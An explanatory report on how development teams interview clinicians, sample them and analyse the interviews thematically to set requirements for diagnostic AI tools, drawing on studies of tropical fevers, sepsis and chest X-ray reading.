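# Using thematic analysis of clinician interviews to set requirements for diagnostic AI tools

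## What the interviews are for, and the terms used

A diagnostic AI tool is software that uses a trained model to suggest, rank or rule out diagnoses for a patient, or to estimate the patient's risk of a condition. Some read a single image, such as a chest X-ray, while others use symptoms, blood results and the notes a doctor typed when the patient arrived. Teams that build these tools often start by interviewing clinicians. They record the conversations, sort what they heard into themes, and use the themes to list what the software must take in, do and show.

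The reason to interview clinicians first is to learn what patient records leave out. This order can seem backwards because models learn from those records, which hospitals hold in enormous numbers, and ten half-hour interviews add almost nothing to that data.

### What patient records leave out

A hospital record shows what doctors found and what they concluded, but rarely how they got from one to the other. In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by having language models write out diagnostic reasoning for 10,400 hospital admissions. They automatically scored each step against an online medical encyclopedia and the hospital's final recorded diagnosis, and regenerated steps that scored badly. Models trained with this reasoning predicted diagnosis codes better than models trained on the same cases without it, by 1.7 to 6.9 points on a 100-point measure that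 weights rare and common codes equally. But when clinicians audited the reasoning, they found that the scoring and regenerating had not improved its quality. Synthetic reasoning can evidently make a model more accurate, but it is poor evidence of what a doctor considered when making a diagnosis.

Records also make it hard to tell what the doctor knew at the time. The diagnosis on file is usually the one made at discharge, but the doctor had to act on the first evening. Frick and colleagues dealt with this by having the language models rank the possible diagnoses without any laboratory results, then revise the ranking using only results from samples drawn within 12 hours of admission. In an interview, a clinician can say which result she was waiting for and what she did in the meantime.

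Some clinical information never reaches the electronic record. Doctors paste text from one visit into the next, use different acronyms for the same condition and often leave out the circumstances of a case, according to *Data over dialogue* (2025), a critique of the hope that AI will make medicine more humane. In *A qualitative study to inform the design and implementation of AI-driven diagnosis*, physicians in India told Chitrapady, Poojari and colleagues (2026) that computers capture laboratory values, but the patient's history often stays in handwritten notes.

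Interviews can also help developers decide what the tool should do. A model trained on discharge diagnoses learns to predict the final diagnosis, but a doctor on the ward may instead need help deciding which test to order next or whether to start an antibiotic tonight. UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging's *The Future of AI for Diagnosis* summarises an argument by the health researcher Julia Adler-Milstein and her co-authors that diagnostic AI has fallen short mostly because its builders aimed to predict final diagnoses. The researchers prefer tools that help with the steps leading to a diagnosis, which they call "wayfinding". A developer who accepts this argument has to find out what those steps are, and clinicians are the obvious people to ask.

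Diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic with experience, and doctors notice it less as it does, according to *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records*. Doctors may therefore be unable to explain their reasoning fully in an interview, and the senior specialists whom teams want to interview may be the least able to do so.

### Conditions that are hard to diagnose

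A hard-to-diagnose condition is one whose early signs overlap with those of other conditions, or whose confirming test is slow, unreliable or unavailable when the doctor must choose a treatment. For example, dengue and scrub typhus can both begin with high fever, headache, muscle pain and a rash, but only scrub typhus needs antibiotics, because it is bacterial and dengue is viral.

*Simple clinical and laboratory predictors to improve empirical treatment strategies* (Tran, Schindler and colleagues, 2022) compared the admission records of 221 patients with confirmed scrub typhus and 387 with confirmed dengue at five hospitals in central Vietnam. The best clue was the eschar, a dark scab where the mite has bitten. A statistical model that used the eschar and six other findings correctly classified 93.7% of the scrub typhus cases and 99.5% of the dengue cases. Without the eschar, those figures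 fell to 76.3% and 92.3%. Another of the model's clues was the patient's work, which the researchers could use only because it had been recorded. Of the scrub typhus patients, 38.5% worked mainly in nature, compared with 15.0% of the dengue patients.

A laboratory test can in principle settle the diagnosis, but often too late. The physicians whom Chitrapady and colleagues interviewed said scrub typhus is best treated in the first week, but the antibody test turns positive only after about a week. With sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the same problem arises within hours. Some patients never get a diagnosis. In *Rapid testing requires clinical evaluation for accurate diagnosis of dengue disease*, a study from southern Malaysia, more than half of the patients with an unexplained fever still had no diagnosis after extensive testing, so a model has no correct label to learn from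 for them.

Interviews are most useful for conditions that have no quick and reliable test. Clinicians still have to decide, and they use clues such as the season or the patient's job, which a developer who hasn't asked them may not think to collect. When such a test exists, clinicians can rely on its result, so there is little reasoning to reconstruct.

### From a remark to a requirement

A doctor asked about a recent patient with fever might say that she had already started an antibiotic by the time the antibody test came back. Most terms in thematic analysis describe what researchers do with a remark like that.

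The interviews are semi-structured, so the interviewer follows a prepared guide but pursues whatever comes up. *List of interview stems used for semi-structured interviews*, a guide from a study of dengue care, begins with a request to remember a recent case, then turns to how the doctor tells dengue from other fevers. Thematic analysis is the family of methods for finding patterns in such interviews by labelling passages with short codes and grouping the codes. For example, a researcher might attach the code "treated before result" to a passage where a doctor describes treating a patient before the test result came back. If other doctors describe the same thing with other tests, the researcher can formulate a theme, a pattern of shared meaning across interviews that makes a point, such as "test results arrive after the decision".

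A theme has to make a point. "Diagnostic challenges" is a topic summary, because it only groups whatever people said on a subject. According to a simple check that Ginsberg, Babbott and Serlachius (2024) pass on in *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods*, a heading is a topic summary if the researcher could have written it before analysing any data.

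A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or show, precise enough that one can check whether the system meets it. For example, a set of test cases and a stopwatch are enough to check the requirement "For an adult in the first seven days of fever, with no antibody result entered, the tool ranks dengue, scrub typhus and malaria by probability within ten seconds." "The tool should support early decisions" is too vague, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same software does so. Elicitation is finding out requirements from the people who will use a system or be affected by it.

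*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) distinguishes an acceptance test, which assesses whether a system satisfies its requirements, from the adequacy of a requirement, which is the degree to which it expresses what the stakeholders truly want. Software can pass every acceptance test against fully adequate requirements and still not improve diagnoses, because clinicians may want something that does not help them. This report therefore uses "stated need" for what a clinician says a tool should show, as distinct from what improves that clinician's decisions.

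Interviews can show whether clinicians trust a tool, but they can't establish whether it is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves their reliance. That depends on how well it performs on their patients. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians thought aloud while they judged how language models had worked through cases, and one thing they looked for was whether a model's questions followed a clinical logic or resembled guesswork. This is sensible, but a model could ask its questions in a logical order and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

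The aim is appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Developers often hope to achieve this through explanations. An explanation is anything a tool shows to account for its output, such as the findings that most influenced it. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance.

### Where the method came from

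Software engineers were defining requirements long before anyone applied the idea to diagnostic AI. In 1981 Barry Boehm summed up requirements as "designing the right thing", as opposed to "designing the thing right", a line quoted in IxDF's online textbook chapter *Requirements Engineering*. In a 2000 work also titled *Requirements Engineering*, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook defined the field as the process of discovering the purpose that people intend a system to serve. They also repeated a warning from cognitive psychology that experts hold much tacit knowledge that they cannot reach by introspection, so their answers may not match their behaviour.

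Builders of medical expert systems had already met that difficulty. An expert system is a program that reasons from knowledge its builders have written down, often as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred such rules. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered general internal medicine. Much of the knowledge came from long sessions between specialists and people who called themselves knowledge engineers, and the work was so slow that the field called it a bottleneck. The specialists' answers became the content of the program. A trained model gets its content from data instead, and interviews help settle what its inputs are, when the tool runs and what appears on the screen.

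Expert systems also raised the problem of explanation. Xie, Chen and Gao (2019), in *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, date the first explanation features in medical programs to XPLAIN, which William Swartout described in 1983, but MYCIN could already display the rules behind its advice. Swartout objected that displaying a rule does not justify it, because the program does not contain the reasons for the rule.

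Thematic analysis, the method used to analyse the interviews, came from psychology. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) called it "poorly demarcated" though already widely used, and set out six phases, from reading and rereading the transcripts to writing the report. Braun and Clarke later recalled, in *Everything changes… well some things do*, that they thought they were writing something to give to their students. According to UWE Bristol (2025), Clarke's university, an analysis by the journal *Nature* ranked the 2006 paper as the third most-cited of the century, with between 100,000 and 230,000 citations depending on the database. Many studies that cite the paper don't follow its method, so a citation alone doesn't show that a team used it. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Braun and Clarke later reviewed 20 health studies that used thematic analysis and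 found that the most common problem was in how the themes were developed.

### The 2019 study of six doctors

These lines of work came together when deep learning produced diagnostic software that nobody could read as a set of rules. Around 2019, researchers began asking doctors what an explanation should contain. One team held interviews about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. Xie and colleagues began by studying how doctors use data, on the hypothesis that doctors would find a system explainable if it "thinks like" a doctor.

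Researchers interviewed six licensed doctors in California in the autumn of 2018, for about an hour each: a pathologist, an orthopaedist, a neurologist, a cardiologist, a family physician and a general physician. Three of the researchers then coded the transcripts, producing 60 codes and 201 quotations. They settled on prioritisation as the theme. By this account, a doctor making a diagnosis mostly decides which of several conflicting pieces of information should count for more. All six said that the work becomes difficult in borderline cases, for instance when a disease is at an early stage or a scan contradicts the examination.

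Xie and colleagues listed six considerations that set a doctor's priorities. Three are textbook matters: how strongly a sign indicates a disease, how reliable the measurement is, and how bad the consequences of ignoring it would be. The other three are seldom recorded: how much time there is, whether the problem falls within the doctor's own specialty, and who will be responsible. Doctors weighed these differently and spoke of colleagues as having "styles".

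All six clinicians already used and trusted software that measures or calculates, but that trust did not extend to software that offers a diagnosis. The cardiologist would welcome a second reader, but said that in a disagreement "everyone will be overwriting the machine-generated interpretation". Appropriate reliance rules out both always overruling the machine and always obeying it. When asked what would help, the pathologist wanted the machine's main reasons in descending order, and the general physician wanted similar past cases or published research.

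Xie and colleagues drew two design suggestions from this. Doctors should be able to set the weight of different kinds of data themselves, on a diagram of their priorities, and the software should be introduced in stages, from measurement to planning tests to proposing diagnoses. Neither is yet a requirement that anyone could check, and the researchers describe their work as preliminary. Because there was only one doctor per specialty, a difference between two doctors could be a difference between specialties. The finding about styles also raises a problem for the starting hypothesis, because if doctors weigh evidence differently, it is unclear which doctor's thinking the software should imitate. Letting each doctor set the weights avoids that choice, but the software may then repeat doctors' own opinions and make them seem more authoritative. The researchers did not build the system, so the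 hypothesis remained untested.

### The order of the work

A team first chooses whom to interview and how many, often stopping at saturation, the point at which further interviews supposedly add nothing new. It then interviews the clinicians, preferably about particular patients, analyses the transcripts into themes, and writes requirements from them. This work has to happen early because it determines which data the team collects. *Development and evaluation of a diagnostic aiding tool*, an Indian plan for a tropical-fever tool, puts interviews and an audit of hospital records in its first phase, and gathers 1,000 cases per disease only after the team has fixed the list of diseases and clinical findings. Finally, the team has to test whether the software meets the requirements and whether clinicians who use it diagnose better. Without the second test, the team can't tell whether the interviews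 led it to the right tool.

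## Choosing whom to interview, and how many

Xie and colleagues interviewed six doctors. Most later teams have interviewed more people, recruiting them through colleagues, mailing lists and word of mouth. How a team recruits matters at least as much as how many people it interviews, because a team that recruits within one circle of contacts can interview for months without meeting anyone who works differently.

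### Convenience, snowball and purposive sampling

Convenience sampling means interviewing whoever is easy to reach and willing to talk. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) used it to recruit 23 doctors in the UK for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They invited doctors through mailing lists and word of mouth, and gave each participant a £50 shopping voucher.

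Clinicians who accept interview invitations differ from those who don't. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, invited 26 clinicians in the Netherlands to discuss what they need to know about an AI tool before using it. Eight took part, eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason. The researchers warn that volunteers are often more engaged with the subject and more positive about it, and many of their interviewees called themselves intrigued by AI. A clinician too busy for a half-hour interview is probably too busy to read a long explanation screen, so the study may have missed the people whose needs differed most.

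In snowball sampling, researchers start with a few people and ask them to recommend others. This suits hospital staff, who are more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger, but people tend to recommend colleagues they get on with, who may think as they do. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), a study of sepsis diagnosis, used this method, starting with the researchers' own colleagues and connections. The participants were five physicians and a nurse, all from one hospital and all users of the same sepsis alert. All six agreed that the alert was no use to them. That is believable, but because they worked at the same hospital, they may well have discussed the alert with one another before the interviews.

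In purposive sampling, the team decides which kinds of people it needs to hear from and then looks for them. For *Health Care Providers’ Perspectives of Clinical Decision Support Tools for Pediatric Sepsis*, researchers in Bangladesh chose three nurses and three physicians at each of three urban hospitals, all with at least a year's experience treating children with sepsis. With nine people from each profession, a view held by every nurse and no physician would have stood out.

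A sample can be both purposive and snowball, because "purposive" describes why someone qualifies and "snowball" describes how the team reached them. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) describe their sampling as both in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They wanted likely users of intensive-care tools in Australia and started with their current and former collaborators, who presumably know more about AI research than most ward staff. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) tried to cover as many intensive-care roles as possible, but recruited by word of mouth at a single hospital in Bristol. Even when a methods section calls a sample purposive, it is worth checking whom the team asked first.

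| Study | Interviewees | Recruitment | Length | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* | 5 physicians and 1 nurse, one US hospital | Snowball | 35 minutes on average | Similar to an earlier design study |
| Clark and colleagues | 3 resident doctors and 4 nurses, one UK hospital | Word of mouth | Two group sessions of about 35 minutes | None given |
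| Mingels and colleagues | 8 clinicians and 8 AI experts, the Netherlands | Convenience and snowball | 30 to 60 minutes | Quota fixed in advance |
| Chitrapady and colleagues | 10 infectious-disease physicians, India | 7 purposive, 3 snowball | 20 to 30 minutes | Saturation after 8, then 2 more |
| Rahman and colleagues | 7 doctors and 7 nurses, Australia | Purposive and snowball | 45 to 60 minutes | Saturation |
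| Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues | 23 doctors, UK | Convenience | 21 minutes (median) | Saturation, with at least 2 per field |

Anyone combining such studies should check that the samples are separate. Like the Dutch study, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024, and the interviewers in the two studies have the same initials. The two papers almost certainly draw on the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

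### How likely a sample is to include a rare need

Suppose that a share p of the intended users has some need, such as a tool that still works when the laboratory is closed. A randomly chosen user lacks the need with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen users all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the interviews include at least one person who has it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

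If one clinician in ten has a need, six interviews have a 47% chance of including at least one clinician who has it, and ten interviews have a 65% chance. The chance would have been 94% if all 26 invited Dutch clinicians had taken part and had been a random sample. Common needs are much easier to find. If half of all clinicians have the need, six interviews have a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

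One mention may not be enough to persuade a team that a need is real. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, extended the calculation to needs mentioned more than once. By their method, a team needs 29 interviews for an 80% chance of interviewing at least two clinicians with a need that 10% of clinicians have.

The formula assumes that everyone who has the need mentions it. If only half of them do, the chances fall to 26% for six interviews, 40% for ten and 74% for 26. It also assumes that the team picks each person at random from all the intended users, which snowball sampling does not do. Suppose one hospital in ten closes its laboratory at night, and everyone who works there needs a tool that can manage without results. If hospitals are of equal size, one clinician in ten has the need. Six clinicians from six randomly chosen hospitals will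 include at least one of them 47% of the time, but six clinicians, or even sixty, from one randomly chosen hospital will do so only 10% of the time. If a snowball sample starts at a university hospital whose laboratory never closes, and stays there, the chance is zero.

Unanimous answers from a few clinicians are also weak evidence that nearly all clinicians agree. If 61% of clinicians held some opinion, six chosen at random would all hold it about one time in twenty. Six clinicians who recommended one another would agree more often than that.

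### Saturation and information power

Most of these teams did not calculate how many people to interview. Three of the six in the table stopped at saturation. The idea comes from grounded theory, a method for building theories from data that the sociologists Glaser and Strauss set out in 1967. They told researchers to keep sampling until new data no longer developed the theory's categories. In health research, saturation now usually means that further interviews produce no new codes or themes. Chitrapady and colleagues used it in this sense when they stopped after eight interviews and added two to check that the themes were stable.

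Several researchers have measured when this happens. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, recorded when each code first appeared in interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. The first six of the thirty interviews in Ghana yielded 73% of the codes eventually found there, and the first twelve yielded 92%. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, found in a set of 25 interviews that nine covered the range of issues, but that understanding those issues took between 16 and 24. Hennink and Kaiser reviewed such tests in 2022 and found that most studies reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews.

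These figures make ten interviews look adequate, but they come mostly from studies of fairly similar people answering questions on a narrow subject. The tests also compare early interviews with later ones from the same sample, so they can't show what people outside it would have added. A snowball sample should saturate early, because similar people repeat one another. *'In the Midst of Every Crisis, Lies Great Opportunity'*, a study of AI in British primary care, has the opposite problem. Its researchers reported saturation after six participants: a former patient, three physiotherapists in different jobs, a general practitioner (GP) and a partner in a GP practice. Most of these roles had only one participant, so it is hard to see how the researchers could know that a second would have added nothing.

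Braun and Clarke object to the concept of saturation itself because it assumes that the data contain a fixed stock of themes that researchers can exhaust. In their reflexive thematic analysis, researchers develop themes by interpreting the data, so there is no fixed stock and a fresh reading can always produce something new. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) notes that reporting checklists include saturation and that people often present it as the "gold standard" for sample size. Braun and Clarke ask researchers to work out whether saturation's assumptions fit their study. By that standard, the Indian fever study is inconsistent, because its researchers say they both used reflexive thematic analysis and reached saturation.

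The objection is weaker for some of what a developer wants from interviews. Doctors use a nearly fixed set of findings to tell dengue from scrub typhus, so a developer can reasonably ask whether the last three interviews added any. But a theme such as "test results arrive after the decision" is an interpretation, and counting codes cannot show that it is complete.

Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016) argue in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* that the more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer people it needs. They call this information power. A study needs fewer interviews if its aim is narrow, its participants know the subject at first hand, it builds on established theory, the conversations are good, and the analysis goes deeply into a few cases instead of comparing many.

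By this standard, the largest sample in the table may not be the richest. The 14 Australian interviews totalled between ten and a half and 14 hours, and the 23 British ones about eight. The seven Bristol clinicians shared 70 minutes of discussion, or ten minutes each, including the facilitators' questions. Length is only a rough guide to quality, but a clinician would find it hard to reconstruct a difficult diagnosis in ten minutes.

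Information power never yields a number, so a team can use it to defend almost any sample. But the team has to give its reasons, which others can dispute. A claim of saturation is harder to dispute, because readers seldom see the record of when each code appeared.

### Who tends to be missing

Senior doctors are often the hardest to book. Clark and colleagues interviewed no consultants, the most senior hospital doctors in Britain, because of staffing problems, and only three of the 23 doctors in the ECG study were consultants. Other studies interviewed few junior clinicians, or none. Half of the Australian interviewees had more than 20 years' experience and only three had less than ten, although two of the 14 said that a clinician's experience affects how much explanation a tool should give. All ten Indian fever physicians had at least a decade of experience.

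Nurses are more consistently underrepresented. The fever and ECG studies include none, and the sepsis study includes one among its six participants, even though nurses at that hospital are the first to deal with sepsis alerts and decide whether to call a physician.

General practitioners and other staff outside hospitals are also scarce in these samples. All eight Dutch clinicians worked in specialist referral centres. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, three of the 22 participants came from primary health centres, and 14 worked in the capital's governorate. Primary-care staff do agree to interviews when a study is about their work. For *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, researchers in the English West Midlands interviewed 15 primary-care prescribers (ten GPs, three nurse practitioners and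 two pharmacists).

For tropical fevers, the most important clinicians missing from the interviews are those in poorly equipped clinics. A physician in Bangalore told Chitrapady and colleagues that a diagnostic tool would help most in places without laboratories, and added that he had access to every investigation. The team recruited from secondary hospitals upwards, so it heard about such places mainly from specialists who work elsewhere. More interviews would not necessarily have corrected this. *ICTD for Healthcare in Ghana* (2009), which covers a remote-consultation system, reports interviews or focus groups with 132 doctors in 15 hospitals, and still lists too many internal-medicine doctors from urban hospitals among its limitations.

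### Matching the sample to the intended users

A workable rule is to base recruitment on the tool's intended use. The team first lists the kinds of site where the tool will run and, for each, who will enter the data, who will see the output and who will choose the treatment. Any combination of site and role that could change what the tool must do is a group to recruit from. The sample fits the intended users when every group includes at least two people from different workplaces and the latest interview in each group added no new requirement. One person per group is too few because the team cannot tell a personal habit from one the group shares, as with Xie and colleagues' six doctors.

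For a tropical-fever tool, the groups might be doctors at health centres without a laboratory, the nurses who would enter symptoms there, junior doctors who admit patients at district hospitals, and infectious-disease specialists at referral hospitals. Two or three interviews with each group would make eight to twelve in total. Chitrapady and colleagues carried out a similar number, ten, but all were with infectious-disease specialists.

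The probability formula shows the benefit of this spread. Suppose that clinics without laboratories employ an eighth of the intended users, and that four in five of those users share a need that nobody else has. One in ten of all intended users then has the need, and ten random interviews have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Two interviews, one at each of two such clinics, have a 96% chance.

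A team that follows the rule is likely to miss needs that are rare within a group. If one member in ten has a need, two interviews have only a 19% chance of including someone who has it. A team that worries about such needs, for instance because missing one could harm a patient, has to interview more people in that group. Some groups will be hard to reach by email or video call. For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021), researchers spent ten days in six rural clinics, watched clinicians use an AI tool for four to six hours a day, and interviewed 22 of them. A team that can neither make such visits nor find interviewees another way should exclude the clinics it can't reach from the tool's intended use until it can interview clinicians there.

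## Asking so that clinicians describe how they reached a difficult diagnosis

Clinicians' answers depend a great deal on how the interviewer asks. One of the ten physicians whom Chitrapady and colleagues interviewed explained that antibodies to leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that causes fever, appear only after five to seven days, which is too late to guide treatment, as is also the case with scrub typhus. A developer learns from this that the tool must work without the antibody test for most of the first week. The researchers also quote the same physician as saying that an AI tool would "Need to open the black box", which is too vague to help a developer much. The difference is probably that the physician had treated leptospirosis, whereas most of the ten had little or no experience of AI diagnostic tools and could offer only a general opinion.

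### Six ways of asking

Studies of diagnostic tools have used at least six ways of asking, often two or three in the same interview.

| Way of asking | What it brings out | Where it falls short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question ("What would you want to see?") | Opinions, and facts about the workplace | People guess about tools they have never used | Chitrapady and colleagues |
| Recall of a recent real case | The order of events, what was missing, what the clinician did meanwhile | Memory fades, and the clinician now knows the outcome | The sepsis study of five physicians and a nurse |
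| Invented patient | Differences between clinicians who have the same facts | The team has already chosen which facts to supply | Clark and colleagues |
| Scenario exercise | How clinicians expect to respond to an event, such as an alert | They may behave differently on a busy ward | Rahman and colleagues |
| Reaction to a mock-up or document | Specific objections and missing items | Discussion rarely strays from what is on the page | Mingels and colleagues |
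| Thinking aloud over real material | What the clinician attends to, and in what order | Rapid judgements pass without a word | *Do I Trust the AI?* |

When asked directly whether they need an explanation tool, users tend to say yes because they see no downside to having one, a pattern Klünder (2025) calls a "why-not mentality" in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements*. Klünder also tested whether the order of questions matters, with staff at a German IT consulting company who used the same personnel-management software. Participants who named their own needs before seeing a list of possible kinds of explanation came up with more needs, of more kinds, than those who saw the list first. Their interviews also ran longer, 16 minutes on average against 12, which may account for part of the gain. Personnel software is very different from diagnostic tools, and a longer list of wishes is not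 necessarily a better one. Still, a team loses nothing by asking open questions before showing anyone a list.

If every clinician gets the same facts about an invented patient, differences in their answers come from the clinicians. But if the written case mentions that the patient is a farmer, the team can't find out which clinicians would have thought to ask about his work. To avoid this, the team can give only the opening complaint, let each clinician request everything else, and note the order of the requests.

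Scenarios are useful for asking about ordinary work, which people seldom remember as an event. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, researchers wrote scenarios of complex but normal situations, based on their earlier observations. They drew each scenario as a chart of tasks against time and asked experts to reflect on it.

When clinicians think aloud, they say what is going through their minds as they work. Ginsberg and colleagues note that this yields focused data and that teams often use it to test a product's usability. It can also show how clinicians reason. *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* describes a study in which clinicians thought aloud over clinical scenarios while using a tool. The researchers analysed the transcripts twice, once for the steps in the clinicians'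 reasoning and once for their comments on the tool. Separating the two is sensible because a clinician who finds a screen confusing may reason well without it.

### The critical decision method

Asking clinicians to recall a real case is more productive when the interviewer follows a procedure. The best-known procedure is the critical decision method, which belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for finding out what people notice, know and decide while they do a job. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on psychologist Gary Klein's website, he developed the method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The techniques multiplied, and *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts them into types and reviews the research that compared them.

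The method grew out of a finding about how experts decide. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) reports that experienced fire commanders seldom compared options side by side. They recognised a situation as typical, and the typical response came to mind. One commander who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the usual harness, saw that it wouldn't work, considered and rejected a second device, and settled on a ladder belt, without ever comparing one device with another. Asking such a person to list the pros and cons invites him to invent a comparison he never made. It is better to ask what he saw and what he concluded from it.

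The interviewer and interviewee first choose an incident together. Klein and MacGregor looked for recent ones, usually from the previous three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. They also welcomed incidents that involved errors. The interviewee then tells the story from start to finish while the interviewer mostly listens, which gives the interviewer an overall picture and puts the interviewee at ease.

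The interviewer next goes back over the story to build a timeline of what happened and what the interviewee knew at each moment. This exposes gaps and contradictions. Together they mark on the timeline the decision points, where someone could reasonably have acted differently, and the moments when the interviewee's understanding changed. An alternative counts even if the interviewee never considered it, as long as a less experienced colleague might have chosen it.

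The interviewer spends most of the interview probing these points, asking what the clinician saw or heard, what the goal was, whether an earlier case came to mind, what information was missing, and where a novice would have gone wrong. Hypothetical questions come last, such as what would have happened if the clinician had done nothing.

*Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015) used this procedure with ten infectious-disease experts in Salt Lake City, each of whom described a recent complex case. For the hypothetical question, interviewers asked how the expert would have responded to a different pathogen. The cases were hard because the patient didn't fit a familiar pattern, because information was missing or contradictory, and because doctors feared blame or disagreed with other teams. One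 expert, worried about a feverish patient with highly resistant bacteria, said that 20 minutes of data were frightening but three days of "the same guy going down for a smoke break" were reassuring. A hospital database is unlikely to record a patient's walks to the smoking area, though they are useful evidence of recovery.

Paramedics gave similarly concrete answers. Klein and MacGregor describe a 1987 study in which Beth Crandall and Klein compiled an inventory of the cues paramedics used to recognise heart attacks, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared. The inventory became the basis of a training video. In another project, the interviews produced case studies of how data analysts worked, which led a sponsor to abandon the expert system it was considering. Interviews with clinicians could also lead a developer to abandon a planned diagnostic tool.

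Later medical teams have adapted the method. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management* (2022), on children with congenital heart disease, drew on two-hour interviews in which emergency doctors and heart specialists each recalled treating an acutely ill child. Comparing the two groups showed which parts of the specialists' reasoning the emergency doctors lacked, and a tool could supply those parts. A study by Saravanan and colleagues, listed by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, combined the method with a Delphi study, in which experts answer successive questionnaires until they largely agree, to decide how to train nurses to recognise sepsis.

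The choice of incident limits what a team can learn. Vivid, difficult cases show how clinicians work when their expertise is most tested, but they will mostly use a diagnostic tool on ordinary patients. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* (2023) therefore used a "routine" version, which limits the doctor to a recent, unremarkable case. *Designing for implementation* (2026), a study of screening for partner violence in Canadian trauma care, used the critical decision method for unusual cases and a second technique, applied cognitive task analysis, for routine work. The second technique breaks the job into tasks and identifies what an expert has to know for each.

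An interviewer with an hour should spend it on decisions that doctors make differently. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), sepsis clinicians said that they start antibiotics, fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure at the first suspicion of sepsis, largely because guidelines and hospital policy tell them to. They doubted that information from an AI would change that. How much fluid they gave, however, varied from doctor to doctor.

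Many teams allow less than an hour for an interview. Chitrapady and colleagues had at most half an hour and divided it among four subjects, from the physicians' experience to AI, which left little time for any one case.

### Sixteen clinicians and a chest X-ray

Interviewers can also ask about how clinicians work without having them fully reconstruct a diagnosis. Dayanandan and Lall (2025), in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, interviewed 16 clinicians for 30 minutes to an hour about reading chest X-rays. Each clinician first demonstrated reading one while the interviewer asked follow-up questions. The researchers showed mock-ups of their software only after that. They also asked which diseases are hard to identify and what those diseases have in common.

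The demonstration revealed habits that a questionnaire would probably have missed. An emergency physician with more than 15 years' experience ignored the left and right markings on the film and oriented himself by the shadows of the heart and stomach, while a general physician with about three years' experience relied on the markings. Clinicians had trouble with conditions at the edges of the lungs, such as a small hernia or air trapped under the diaphragm, and with faint patterns such as early pneumonia. The collarbone can hide the upper part of the lung.

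The answers about lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer, show why it is useful to ask clinicians for reasons. Earlier research attributed missed nodules to their size and unpredictable position. An oncologist offered another explanation, that doctors who suspect nodules order a CT scan, so nobody looks for them on X-rays. If that is right, software that checks for nodules only when a doctor asks will miss the same patients.

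Mock-ups were useful for the narrower question of how much of the image to show around a suspicious area. Clinicians preferred a close-up for calcium deposits but wanted to see the whole chest for an enlarged aorta, because they judge enlargement by comparison.

The evidence that clinicians want this particular software is weaker. Dayanandan and Lall conclude that clinicians prefer systems that mimic their own method, which the software does by leading them through the chest region by region. But one general physician said he had no time for that sequence and looked for whatever fitted the patient's symptoms. The researchers were asking about their own design, and they recruited participants from their institute's hospital and through members of their laboratory. None of the 16 participants was a radiologist, although the software follows the way radiologists read. Clinicians can also name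 only the diseases they know they miss, so interviews won't reveal errors that nobody discovered.

### Whether people can say why they decided

All these techniques assume that people can report something true about their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that they often can't. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice usually infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than observe the actual one.

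A doctor who suspected scrub typhus might tell an interviewer that she was led to it by the patient's rash, which textbooks list, when his muddy boots first made her think of it. The developer would then learn only what the textbooks already contain.

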